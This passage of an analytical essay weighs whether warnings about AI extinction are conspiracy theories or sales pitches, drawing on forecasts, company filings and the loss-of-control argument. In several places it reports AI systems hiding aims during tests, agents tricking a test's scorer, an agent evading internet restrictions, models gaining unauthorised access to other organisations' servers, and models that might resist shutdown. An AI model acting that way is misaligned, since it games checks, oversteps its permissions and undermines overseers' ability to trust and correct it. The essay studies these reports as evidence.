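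On profit, Heaven suggests that if there are puppet masters, they are the heads of the AI companies, who have promoted AGI the most. The further claim that these executives know AGI is a myth and work together to hide this is a conspiracy theory in Keeley's neutral sense, which does not make it false. Determining whether companies stage the warnings to sell their products requires evidence about the companies.

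### Forecasts that move

Part of the trouble with flexibility is that the term AGI has no settled definition. Legg, who suggested the term, told MIT Technology Review that he had no especially clear definition in mind and did not feel he needed one. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* collects later attempts to define it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions "all over the map", from systems that match people to a new form of superintelligent life.

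Someone could test a forecast that used the profit definition, and perhaps one that used OpenAI's. A forecast becomes hard to test when its author can switch definitions afterwards. Those who give the warning can avoid this problem by leaving out the term and describing what AI systems would do and what people could no longer do about it.

Heaven's example of a failed expectation is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. It disappointed enthusiasts, who then predicted a later date for AGI instead of doubting that it would come. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles at McMaster University, told Heaven about an extreme case, a community in Arizona called People Unlimited whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others concluded that the dead had brought it on themselves, so no death could count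 against the belief.

AI companies also have a commercial reason to keep predicting that AGI is close. A senior executive at one company told the magazine that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because any later date would put off recruits from the trading firm Jane Street.

But honest forecasters also move their dates later. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that current methods will produce AGI within ten years, with an equal chance in each year, and 50% likely that they never will. Five years pass without AGI. That outcome was certain if the methods never produce AGI and 50% likely if they do, so her confidence in the methods should fall from 50% to 33%. Her expected date, if the methods do work, should also move later, because the first five years have passed. Moving the date later without losing any confidence in the methods is a sign of evasion.

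It also helps to know whether forecasters wrote down beforehand what would count as a failed prediction, and whether they change their views as much in response to evidence against their theory as to evidence for it. Someone who explains each failed prediction with a reason that came up only afterwards is behaving like the immortals in Arizona. The GPT-5 example is incomplete by this standard, because Heaven reports that believers postponed their dates but not whether they also became less sure.

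Forecasts of extinction are hard to check even when they have a date. The low end of Hubinger's estimate is a 10% chance within a decade, while a sceptic might say 0.1%. Survival to 2036 has a probability of 90% under the first forecast and 99.9% under the second, so it would favour the sceptic's forecast by a factor of only about 1.1.

Any forecast of an unlikely event has this weakness, including an engineer's estimate that a dam has a one in ten chance of failing. But the engineer can still inspect the concrete and the gates. Similarly, some of the warning's predictions concern steps on the way to disaster, such as AI systems taking over AI research, and these can be shown to be false without waiting for a disaster.

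Common Dreams reports Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act before it is too late. The warning is harder to refute than its deadline suggests, because when the year is up, nobody will be able to tell whether it has become too late.

### An AI system that hides its aims

One version of the warning does resemble a theory that no evidence can disprove. Some researchers fear that a capable AI system would hide its aims during testing and act on them later. On this view, a test that finds nothing wrong proves little, and a determined believer could even take it as a sign of cunning.

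Keeley wrote about human plotters, but his discussion of unfalsifiability fits this case well. He denies that unfalsifiability is what makes bad conspiracy theories bad. Physicists can insist on falsifiable claims because neutrinos don't try to avoid detection. But Nixon tried to hide his actions, and investigators who had given up when the early evidence failed to appear would have missed Watergate. So it is reasonable to allow for concealment if there is independent reason to think that the thing under study has a motive and the capacity to conceal. For AI systems, that reason has to come largely from their behaviour, and the attempts by OpenAI's agents to trick a test's scorer are at least relevant.

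Passing a test is some evidence that a model has no hidden aims, even if the model could be concealing them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has hidden aims, and that a test would expose such aims 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the model fails the test, the estimate should rise to 60%. If it passes, the estimate should fall to about 16%. The fall is small because the test is weak, but by the rules of probability, passing must lower the estimate if failing would have raised it. Someone who would count a failure as evidence for the warning, but doesn't count a pass as any evidence against it, has made the warning self-sealing.

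Keeley argues that the real fault in bad conspiracy theories is that they require more and more distrust. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, one theory held that federal firearms agents had known of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so the theory had to include the FBI in the cover-up, and then reporters too. Each addition makes the theory less believable, and someone who follows it far enough has no source left to trust about anything.

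Believing the warning about AI does not currently require much distrust of this sort, since believers rely largely on the same experiments and company reports that sceptics read. But if independent evaluators used many different methods and kept finding that AI systems had no hidden aims, and believers answered each time that the systems had fooled the evaluators, the warning would come to resemble the Oklahoma City theory.

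### Who holds the article of faith?

Heaven suggested to Krueger that AGI sounds like an article of faith. Krueger, who thought in 2025 that AGI was perhaps five years away, called this "completely backwards". In his view, the people relying on faith are those who insist that AGI won't happen. He added that nobody knows for sure, but that he sees no obvious reason it wouldn't.

The reply works against some of what Heaven writes. Heaven calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and he denies that intelligence is a quantity that people can keep increasing with more data or computing power. His evidence is that clever people aren't clever at everything, and some Nobel laureates, for example, play the piano badly. That is true of people, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't outdo them at nearly everything, or at enough things to be dangerous.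 Anyone who is certain that no machine could do this is claiming more than the evidence supports.

Krueger's reply does not work against someone who merely doubts. Vallor told MIT Technology Review that there is no real evidence that AGI is inevitable or around the corner, and agreeing with her requires no faith. The lack of an obvious obstacle is also weak evidence that AGI will arrive by a particular date. In the 1950s many physicists saw no obvious obstacle to fusion power within a few decades, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

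Sceptics can postpone their forecasts too. Someone who said that real intelligence meant beating a grandmaster, then writing a decent essay, then proving a new theorem, has twice raised the standard for calling a machine intelligent. That may be honest if chess turned out to require less intelligence than people had thought, but it needs the same scrutiny as a believer's revised forecast.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

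Scholars had compared talk about AI with religion well before Heaven did. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, a flawed world gives way to a perfect one, which people enter in purified bodies or, in Moravec's and Kurzweil's version, as software. Geraci was writing mainly about people who looked forward to the change.

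Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, instead argued in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements. They grouped these under the acronym TESCREAL, beginning with transhumanism (the hope of using technology to overcome human limits). An explainer on the movements by the organisation Globaia reproduces one of the paper's quotations, in which Goertzel predicted in 2010 that people would develop "scientific 'future magic'".

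The fears also look religious. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* describes Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who did not help to create it. Yudkowsky thought the idea so dangerous that he banned discussion of it on his site for years. A Lawfare article on a book by the science writer Adam Becker describes a vision that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge loosely shared. In the hopeful version, people use AI to turn stars and galaxies into resources, and in the fearful one, AI uses up humanity.

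Much of this history seems right. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* goes further and argues that the prophesied AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, and that these similarities make the warnings less of a concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. This is an argument from origins, which tries to settle whether a belief is true by showing where it came from or what it resembles.

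The history of cosmology shows why such arguments fail. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", and some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported a faint radiation of the kind that a hot, dense beginning should have left behind, and most physicists came to accept the idea even though it still sounded like Genesis.

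The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. Sunstein and Vermeule describe a man who believes there are fires inside the earth because the god Vulcan told him so in a dream. He is right, but he has no good reason for his belief. Someone who fears AI because of the *Terminator* films, or because the fear gives life a purpose, is in a similar position, and others should give the fear no weight as evidence. They can still examine the argument that a badly chosen training score may produce behaviour nobody wanted, since that argument doesn't depend on why anyone fears AI.

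The warning's likeness to religion is useful as a hint about which parts of it to check. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for the organisation AI Impacts, told Heaven that people imagine the arrival of AGI as an event. A loss of control need not be a single event like an apocalypse, because people could hand over decisions gradually. Anyone who expects it to happen all at once should therefore be able to give a technical reason.

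### Claims that do fit the definition

Some claims about technology are conspiracy theories by any definition. New Humanist's *The digital world is a playground for the tinfoil hat brigade* describes the belief that shadowy global rulers can shut off the internet worldwide with a single button. In 2023, rumours spread online that OpenAI had achieved AGI and was hiding it from the public. The Wise Wolf's *AI Companies Just Admitted They are ‘Evil’*, an article in a fringe newsletter, claims that AI executives know their systems are demons from another dimension and hide this because the public would otherwise smash the machines.

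The newsletter's theory has all five of Keeley's features. It uses one secret to explain a set of loosely connected incidents, including Musk's remark in 2014 that AI was "summoning the demon" and a church that a former Google engineer registered in 2017. Amodei has written that his industry does not understand how its own AI systems work on the inside. Researchers who warn about AI believe him and are worried, whereas The Wise Wolf takes the same admission as proof that he is playing dumb.

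Anyone who holds the demon theory has to distrust more and more people. Some capable models are free for anyone to download, and independent university researchers study their inner workings, so those researchers would have to be hiding the truth too. The rumour about hidden AGI began as a more reasonable suspicion, since companies do test models privately before releasing them. But such a secret would be hard to keep, because employees leave for rival firms and a few, like Coxon, resign with public warnings. Coxon accused his former employers of racing towards superintelligence, but he did not accuse them of hiding one.

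## Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

AI companies could profit from fear without a secret plot, by saying in public whatever suits them. Jacob Coxon expected this suspicion and wrote in his resignation posts that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Some critics think frightening claims advertise how powerful the product is. Others think the claims help companies win rules that burden competitors, and still others think rich donors fund the concern. Evidence for one of these charges may not support the others.

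### Danger as an advertisement for power

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises a technology by repeating its makers' claims about its power. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tells investors it is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, a supposed power Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is repeating Meta's sales pitch.

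Vinsel was complaining about critics, who need not gain anything from the hype they repeat. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which features an interview with him, applies the idea to the people selling the technology. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, does the same and describes criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a company's own product. Jones accepts that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack infrastructure, but complains that constant exaggeration makes such risks harder to take seriously.

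The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies need enormous sums of money, which investors will supply only if the technology seems powerful enough to justify the price. Warning that AI could end civilisation presumably makes it seem that powerful. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and that they can be "both alarmist and advertising". His charge is more careful than Jones's, but it is harder to test because it includes no claim about what the companies believe.

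Parmy Olson's April 2026 column in The Straits Times, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, offers circumstantial evidence that the warnings are a sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it announced, with a slick video, that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model on similar grounds in 2019. Olson also cites research dating back to the 1940s that found people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. She concedes that outsiders who could not examine Mythos could hardly tell how much of the warning was scaremongering.

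The companies' paid advertising gives this theory less support. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, the advertisements would probably use it. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares AI companies to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave paralyses its owners and might also wipe out humanity. He is right that such a pitch would put off most customers, but an investor who would never buy the microwave might still buy shares in a company that could replace half the economy.

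### Fear as a way to win favourable rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its largest firms shape regulation to serve their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

The theory behind the accusation is sound. If a new law required every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety audits, a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close. Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, would barely notice. Large firms have supported regulation for such reasons before. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would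 protect the leading brand. But the danger of cigarettes was real, even though Philip Morris had an interest in the law.

The companies' lobbying only partly fits the accusation. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licences for powerful AI models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and in 2024 the company opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047. A company that wanted strict rules to shut out its rivals would not have lobbied against them.

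Anthropic fits the accusation better, because it has spent money lobbying for more regulation, as Smith notes. But SB 53, the California law it endorsed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which makes it a poor way to shut out start-ups. Critics have more reason to be suspicious when a company asks for rules against releasing model weights for anyone to download, since those rules would hurt competitors who give their models away.

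Regulatory capture can also mean getting weak rules. *The Flood*, Leicht's essay on the politics of AI, describes a draft federal bill that would strengthen oversight of the most advanced AI but also override many state laws, as the industry had long requested. A company that wants one mild federal law in place of fifty stricter ones would gain little from public panic about extinction. After Coxon resigned, some politicians called for hearings and pauses, and one member of Congress has since demanded a ban on superintelligence, which would hit OpenAI and Anthropic first.

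### The donors behind the concern

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes the charge of capture and also alleges a network with two camps. One is a group of true believers around San Francisco, many of them effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), and the other is a corporate camp led by companies such as Anthropic. The article accuses both of wanting to keep AI in the hands of like-minded people. It also grants that most of those who give the warning are sincere, so the danger it describes is that a small group gains too much power, whatever the group believes.

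There is such a network, and funding has connected its members. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It has also supported AI Impacts, whose surveys people often cite as evidence of concern. *Politico* reported in 2023 that the foundation's money had helped pay for AI fellows in congressional offices. Leicht, who wants AI safety to have more political influence, writes that only a handful of advocacy groups work on it in Washington and that one narrow school of thought about tactics dominates them.

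This charge may become stronger now that Anthropic has listed its shares. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts each of the seven founders' wealth at about $20 billion at the offer price, so the pledge comes to roughly $110 billion. Only some of that will go to AI-related causes, but even a small part would be a lot of money for a small field. Groups that warn about AI companies would then depend on donors whose wealth rises with Anthropic's value.

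None of this shows that donors created the concern. Turing and Wiener had no such donors, and Hinton changed his mind late in his career without needing to be paid to do so. Money is more likely to have affected how many people work on the subject and how often politicians hear from them. Donors also fund the other side. A political fund called Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Much of that money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leicht says high-profile industry spending has led some candidates to avoid commenting on AI at all.

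### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the critics in October 2026. He considers all these stories about corporate motives "clearly false" because experts outside the big companies worry just as much, the executives voiced the same fears before they had AI companies, and the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

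Alexander cites a survey in which, he says, over half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Smith, reading a chart from the same survey, puts the share at about a third. The survey included more than one version of the question, which may explain the difference. Either figure would mean that many researchers with no stake in Anthropic take the risk seriously, which is enough to refute the claim that only people with something to sell are worried.

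Alexander's individual examples are weaker. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he left to speak out. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, as Alexander says, but he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon formed or developed their views while working at AI companies. They are independent in that they no longer profit from a rising share price, which matters for the charge of marketing, but they did not reach their conclusions separately.

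The shared background dates back to at least 2013, when Amodei took part in a debate with Yudkowsky and other people concerned about AI safety. Alexander's evidence about Amodei includes a 62-page record of that debate, which shows that Amodei was thinking about the danger early. Christiano later wrote a well-known paper on AI safety with him. Agreement within such a circle is limited evidence, as is agreement among Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic. The survey's respondents are better evidence here because most of them never belonged to that circle.

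Amodei, Musk and Altman all voiced fears about AI before they founded their AI companies. In 2013, Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. He asked for something very similar nine years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

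These statements are hard to explain as advertising, because the products did not yet exist. But a warning can later serve a business interest, and Altman's case shows how soon that can happen. In May 2015, three months after his warning, he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public. Altman may have sincerely held the fear, but by then it was also a reason to found a company and a way to recruit a rich backer.

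Altman's public message has also shifted. He spoke of "existential risk" in 2023. Smith reports that he once put the chance of extinction at about 2% and more recently called it only "big enough to take seriously". By April 2026, according to Olson, he and his peers talked more about jobs and cyberattacks. An honest estimate can change, but a company also has reasons to drop a message that is no longer useful. Amodei's record is more consistent, so Alexander's second argument applies better to him than to Altman.

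Big Technology, a technology newsletter, argued in September that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing. It said they could lead to pauses in data centre construction just when AI companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations, and could also hurt two of those companies' plans to sell shares.

Anthropic's share sale shows that the warnings were at least not disastrous for the company. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the sale and an accompanying private placement raised more than $107 billion, in the largest listing in history, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The sale came ten weeks after Coxon's resignation, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down more than 11% since early October.

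The sale does not show that fear raised the price. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year had grown by about 1,300%, reason enough for investors to want the shares. Before the sale, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) had reported estimates of the company's value as high as $2 trillion, so the warnings may have lowered the price, or the falling market may have. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. The sale does weaken the argument that no rational company would tolerate such talk, because Anthropic tolerated it and still raised more money than any company had before.

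### What sincerity and strategy predict

There are at least three hypotheses about a company that warns of AI danger: it is honest, it is calculating, or it is both, since a person can believe in a danger and also choose when to mention it. Critics and defenders often argue as if only the first two were possible.

| Conduct | Sincere only | Strategic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings before there was anything to sell | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
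| Message to investors | The same as to the public | Whatever raises the price | The same core, in a tone that suits investors |
| Restraint that costs the company money | Yes, if it seems likely to reduce the danger | Only if it pays off later | When the cost is bearable or others share it |
| Lobbying | For rules that reduce the danger, even costly ones | For rules that hurt rivals more | For real rules that the company can live with |
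| Employees who fear the worst | Some leave at a loss | They wait for their shares | Some leave, and others stay and get rich |

Almost any conduct fits the column for "both," so each example adds little support for that hypothesis. The useful evidence is conduct that would be surprising if one of the purer hypotheses were true.

A company that keeps building AI may still sincerely fear it, though many people think a company that truly feared extinction would stop. Smith, who believes the fears are sincere, thinks the companies continue mainly because they expect someone worse to build superintelligence if they don't. People who share the fear also disagree about whether it obliges them to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people building something that might kill everyone should normally stop and urge others to stop too. Alexander replies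 that companies and employees who stop alone may leave the work to people who care less about safety.

### Pauses, pledges and resignations

OpenAI has accepted some delays to its own work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of that month. It paused more work in September after another agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

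Delaying a product shows that a company takes unauthorised actions or misuse seriously, since a company that only wanted to look powerful could have advertised the danger and released the model anyway. But a delay is weak evidence that the company expects extinction. The pauses followed a break-in at another firm and brought the attention of senators and regulators, so OpenAI had ordinary legal and commercial reasons for caution. Even Meta, whose chief executive saw no need for a general slowdown, delayed a model.

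Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology and that the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is still fighting the label in court and warns investors that the dispute may drive customers away. The company is evidently willing to lose money for a principle, but this principle concerns what people do with AI, which is separate from the fear that AI systems will act on their own.

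That same month Anthropic dropped a promise that did concern the main fear. Its earlier safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Semafor* reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Someone who thinks a careless rival would take over if Anthropic paused can defend the change. Still, Anthropic made the promise when keeping it required little sacrifice and dropped it when keeping it might have meant losing its position, so anyone who had predicted that commercial pressure would win was right in this case.

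Anthropic's plans give further grounds for doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus (S-1), finds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Its business plan depends on AI systems that help to improve AI systems, the process that Hubinger fears. Its computing commitments are estimated at between about $500 billion and $800 billion, depending on what one counts, and the Los Angeles Times reports that many of these contracts can't be cancelled. Anthropic has therefore chosen commitments that would make a future pause very expensive.

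Resignations are better evidence of sincerity, at least for the people who resign. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Big Technology points out that a whistleblower can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. These might make up some of the loss, but someone seeking money would be unlikely to give up Anthropic shares weeks before the company listed. Coxon's sincerity is weak evidence that the executives who stayed are sincere, however.

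### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a good test of whether the warnings are a sales pitch, because companies must tell investors about material risks and shareholders can sue if a company hides one. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section runs to 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. In it, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models may resist shutdown. The company adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

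The legal duty to disclose also makes the warnings less revealing. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common; a lawyer loses nothing by adding another. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the danger plausible enough to mention, but it is weaker evidence of how likely the founders think it is.

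Mowshowitz, who believes the danger is real, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. Yet Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a figure investors might want to know. If Anthropic thought extinction talk raised its share price, the prospectus would be the obvious place to emphasise it. The company softened the message instead, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its warnings are simply a sales pitch.

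Serazio's subtler version of the argument still holds. In their letter in the same filing, the founders describe building AI as harnessing "cognition itself" and say anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good. Here the danger does show how powerful the product is. They then present Anthropic as the company that will help the world avoid the danger, which gives a frightened investor a reason to buy.

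Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Mills reports that the company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. If Anthropic had wanted to use fear as a sales pitch, claiming that the models had their own aims would have served it better. But the milder account would also suit a company that wanted to reassure investors, so outsiders have reason to check it.

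Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes, so buyers of the ordinary shares can never outvote them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. If Anthropic then chooses profit, that will be the founders' decision and they will find it hard to blame shareholders, although the company's computing contracts and competitors may leave them with few good options.

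### How much a motive should count

A warning is weaker evidence when its source profits from alarm. Suppose a disinterested expert would issue a warning 80% of the time if a danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance the danger was real should raise that to about 67% after hearing the warning. Suppose instead the warning came from a company that profits from alarm and would issue it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The same listener should then raise the estimate only to about 27%.

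If the company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%. The warning should lower the estimate only if the company would be less likely to give it when the danger was real, and a profit motive doesn't normally have that effect. People who reason that AI must be safe because Amodei has shares to sell are wrongly treating the warning as evidence against the danger.

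Financial interest is also a reason to discount reassurances. Jensen Huang, who rejects the forecasts of extinction, sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is not worried, runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. The technology critic Paris Marx, writing in September after Coxon's resignation, advised readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where AI is heading. That advice is sound for everyone in the industry, including those who say there is nothing to fear.

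Independent evidence doesn't need to be discounted for the companies' commercial interests. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in at its servers, OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents, so the first report came from the victim and can't have been OpenAI's marketing. METR and Redwood Research later examined what the agents had done. A critic could object that METR grew out of the non-profit that Christiano founded, and that it relied on records from OpenAI. Those are reasons to want more evaluators from other backgrounds with better access, but the break-in happened whether or not AI executives are honest.

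There is much less independent evidence for the larger claims. A forecast of extinction can't be checked against logs, so people who put the chance at 10% rely on an argument about future AI systems and on the judgement of those who find it convincing. Many of those people know one another, and some will be very rich if AI succeeds. Their estimates deserve less trust than their reports of what AI systems have already done, so readers have to assess the argument itself.

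## The argument for losing control, and the objections to each premise

Most arguments that people could lose control of AI rest on five premises:

1. People will build AI systems that plan better than people do.
2. These systems will pursue goals across many situations, not only within a single task.
3. Some of those goals will differ from what the developers intended.
4. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so the systems will tend to seek both.
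5. People may fail to notice and correct this in time.

If all five premises are true, people may lose control of AI systems. Extinction would require a further step, because systems that nobody can shut down would not necessarily kill everyone.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the fourth premise in 2008, and Bostrom combined it with the others in *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, makes a much more confident version of the argument. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level and that a superintelligence would very likely have goals, and the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if anyone builds one with methods like today's. Someone can reject that forecast and still find the five premises probable enough to worry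 about.

### Whether AI systems will outplan people

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to the idea of intelligence he sees behind the first premise. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

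In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that believers treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The writer Richard Hanania suggests in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that arguments about IQ have primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that includes all species and machines.

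Alexander replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. In his view, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass people. He cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test. He also cites a spoof paper which argues that no machine can be bigger than a person because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

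The 80% figure shows that scores on existing tests rise together, perhaps partly because developers train newer models on more of everything. It doesn't show that the ability to outmanoeuvre a government rises with them. But Pinker's objection doesn't defeat the premise either, because a dangerous system wouldn't have to beat people at everything and might need only programming, strategy and persuasion. Uneven abilities could even make a system more dangerous if it were excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging when not to.

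Pinker's point about experiments is more useful as an argument about how fast AI systems could gain power. However intelligent a system is, it can't know the result of a drug trial before patients have taken the drug, which is a reason to doubt that an AI system could become all-powerful over a weekend. But people face the same limit, so it doesn't stop AI systems from planning better than people.

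Pinker's and Alexander's forecasts also bear on the premise. In 2022 they and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in a long email argument about whether larger language models would keep getting more capable. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 did. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

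This record is a reason to trust Alexander's judgement about the trend more than Pinker's, but it doesn't show how far the trend will go. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but says nobody has a compelling argument for where. Bensinger and colleagues point to the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. That shows there is nothing special about the human level. But a Go program can learn from millions of games against itself, each with a clear score, and nobody has a comparable simulator for running a country.

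Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that each token, or small piece of text, that a model writes has some probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, so an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are irretrievable is doubtful. Models often detect their own mistakes, and an AI agent that writes a faulty program gets an error message and can try again.

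LeCun's broader complaint is that text teaches a system too little about the physical world for it to plan there. He may be right, but he is objecting to one method, training on text. He is working on another and expects machines to surpass people eventually, so he and Alexander disagree about how and when the first premise will come true.

### Whether they will have goals, and the wrong ones

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, warns that the field has always been full of misleading human metaphors. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes her complaint that people glibly apply words such as "thinking" and "understanding" to "very un-human-like computer processing". Her warning applies to the second premise because "goal" is another such word. An AI agent that tries hard to pass a test on Monday may carry nothing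 over to its next run, though it's natural to imagine that it still wants something on Tuesday.

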